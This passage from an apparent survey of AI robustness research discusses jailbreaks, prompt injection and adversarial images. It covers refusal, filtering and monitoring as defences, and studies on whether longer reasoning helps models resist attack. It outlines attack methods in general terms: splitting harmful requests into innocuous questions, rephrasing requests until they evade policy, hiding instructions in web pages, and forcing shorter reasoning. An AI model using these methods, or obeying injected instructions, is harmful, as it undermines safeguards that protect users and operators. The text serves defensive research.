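One reply is that these problems are harder because they are realistic, now that researchers have stopped assuming an artificial limit on the attacker, as Gilmer and colleagues had urged. Rando and colleagues accept that showing a real vulnerability is useful even when nobody can define the harm precisely. They recommend narrower problems with exact rules for scientific understanding, and doubt that a field unable to solve those will solve the broader ones. However, failure on the narrow problems does not imply failure for every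 deployed system, because its operator may have defences that the narrow rules exclude.

### Refusal, monitoring and limits on access

Some researchers think jailbreaks may be easier to prevent than adversarial images, because a chatbot can refuse a request and only has to avoid certain content. A standard ImageNet test gives a classifier no credit for declining to answer, so the classifier has to find the right label for every altered image. Rando and colleagues object that an attacker can break a harmful request into questions that each seem harmless. A model that refuses everything would be safe but useless, so a test of refusal must also measure how many legitimate requests the model still answers.

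The operator can also check inputs and replies with separate filters, suspend accounts and keep the model's parameters private. Keeping parameters private helps most against jailbreak images, which are easy to make with full access to a model but seldom work on other models. It helps less against misreading, as the results on GPT-5.4 and its competitors show. Suspending accounts does little when an honest user unknowingly passes on an attacker's document or picture.

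Rando and colleagues accept that layers of protection reduce harm to users, but warn that complex, secret systems are difficult for outsiders to test. A system that stops most attacks may also still fail against the worst one. Stopping most attacks may be enough when failures are minor and reversible, but it is less reassuring when a single successful attack could do great damage.

### More reasoning at run time

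Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and their operators can let them reason for longer. In January 2025, Zaremba and colleagues tested whether longer reasoning made OpenAI's early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, harder to attack. The models had no adversarial training for these tasks. In arithmetic problems where the attacker controlled a passage the model had been told to ignore, attacks usually succeeded less often as the models reasoned for longer, and the success rate often approached zero. The same happened in most tests with instructions hidden in web pages.

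For images, they tested a version of o1 that accepts pictures on two sets. One was ImageNet-A. The other contained images that other researchers had perturbed to fool Google's Bard, with L_infinity changes of up to 16/255, four times the usual ImageNet budget. These images had also fooled GPT-4V 45% of the time. More reasoning generally raised accuracy on both sets, but it also raised accuracy on the unperturbed versions of the Bard images, so part of the gain may reflect better classification in general. Nobody had designed the images to fool o1, so the test gives only an upper bound on its robustness to such perturbations.

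More reasoning did not reliably help when the policy was ambiguous. Attackers could still rephrase a harmful request until answering it no longer clearly broke the rules. Zaremba and colleagues note that reasoning can help a model apply a rule but cannot supply a rule that is missing. Forty human testers needed an average of 11.0 attempts to break o1-preview at the lowest reasoning setting and 22.6 at the highest, with little difference among the three settings in between.

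Attackers can also target the reasoning itself. Some attacks made o1-mini reason less, which left it more vulnerable, although an operator could watch for unusually short reasoning. At all but the lowest setting, attacks also succeeded more often in the 5% of cases with the longest reasoning than in typical ones, apparently because the model had become stuck in unproductive loops.

*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern in 12 open models. Raising the limit on reasoning from 100 to 16,000 tokens increased the share of injected instructions that one of them, QwQ-32B, ignored from about 35% to 75%. Resistance to harmful requests hardly changed.

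The result reversed when Wu and colleagues counted unsafe content in the reasoning as a failure. For another model, robustness to injected instructions fell from about 90% to below 20%. If every token has at least a chance p of revealing something unsafe, the chance that L tokens reveal something is at least

1 − (1 − p)^L

With p = 0.01%, this probability is about 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. Whether it matters depends on the attacker's goal. A secret that appears in visible reasoning has leaked, but a model that mentions an injected instruction while reasoning may still decline to follow it.

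*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that extra computation at run time helped most when a model was already fairly robust, for example through adversarial training. That could explain why Nie and colleagues found that more reasoning did not reliably defend against their images and sometimes made the errors worse. If the vision encoder has already represented a panda as something like a dog, the language model may have little correct information to reason from.
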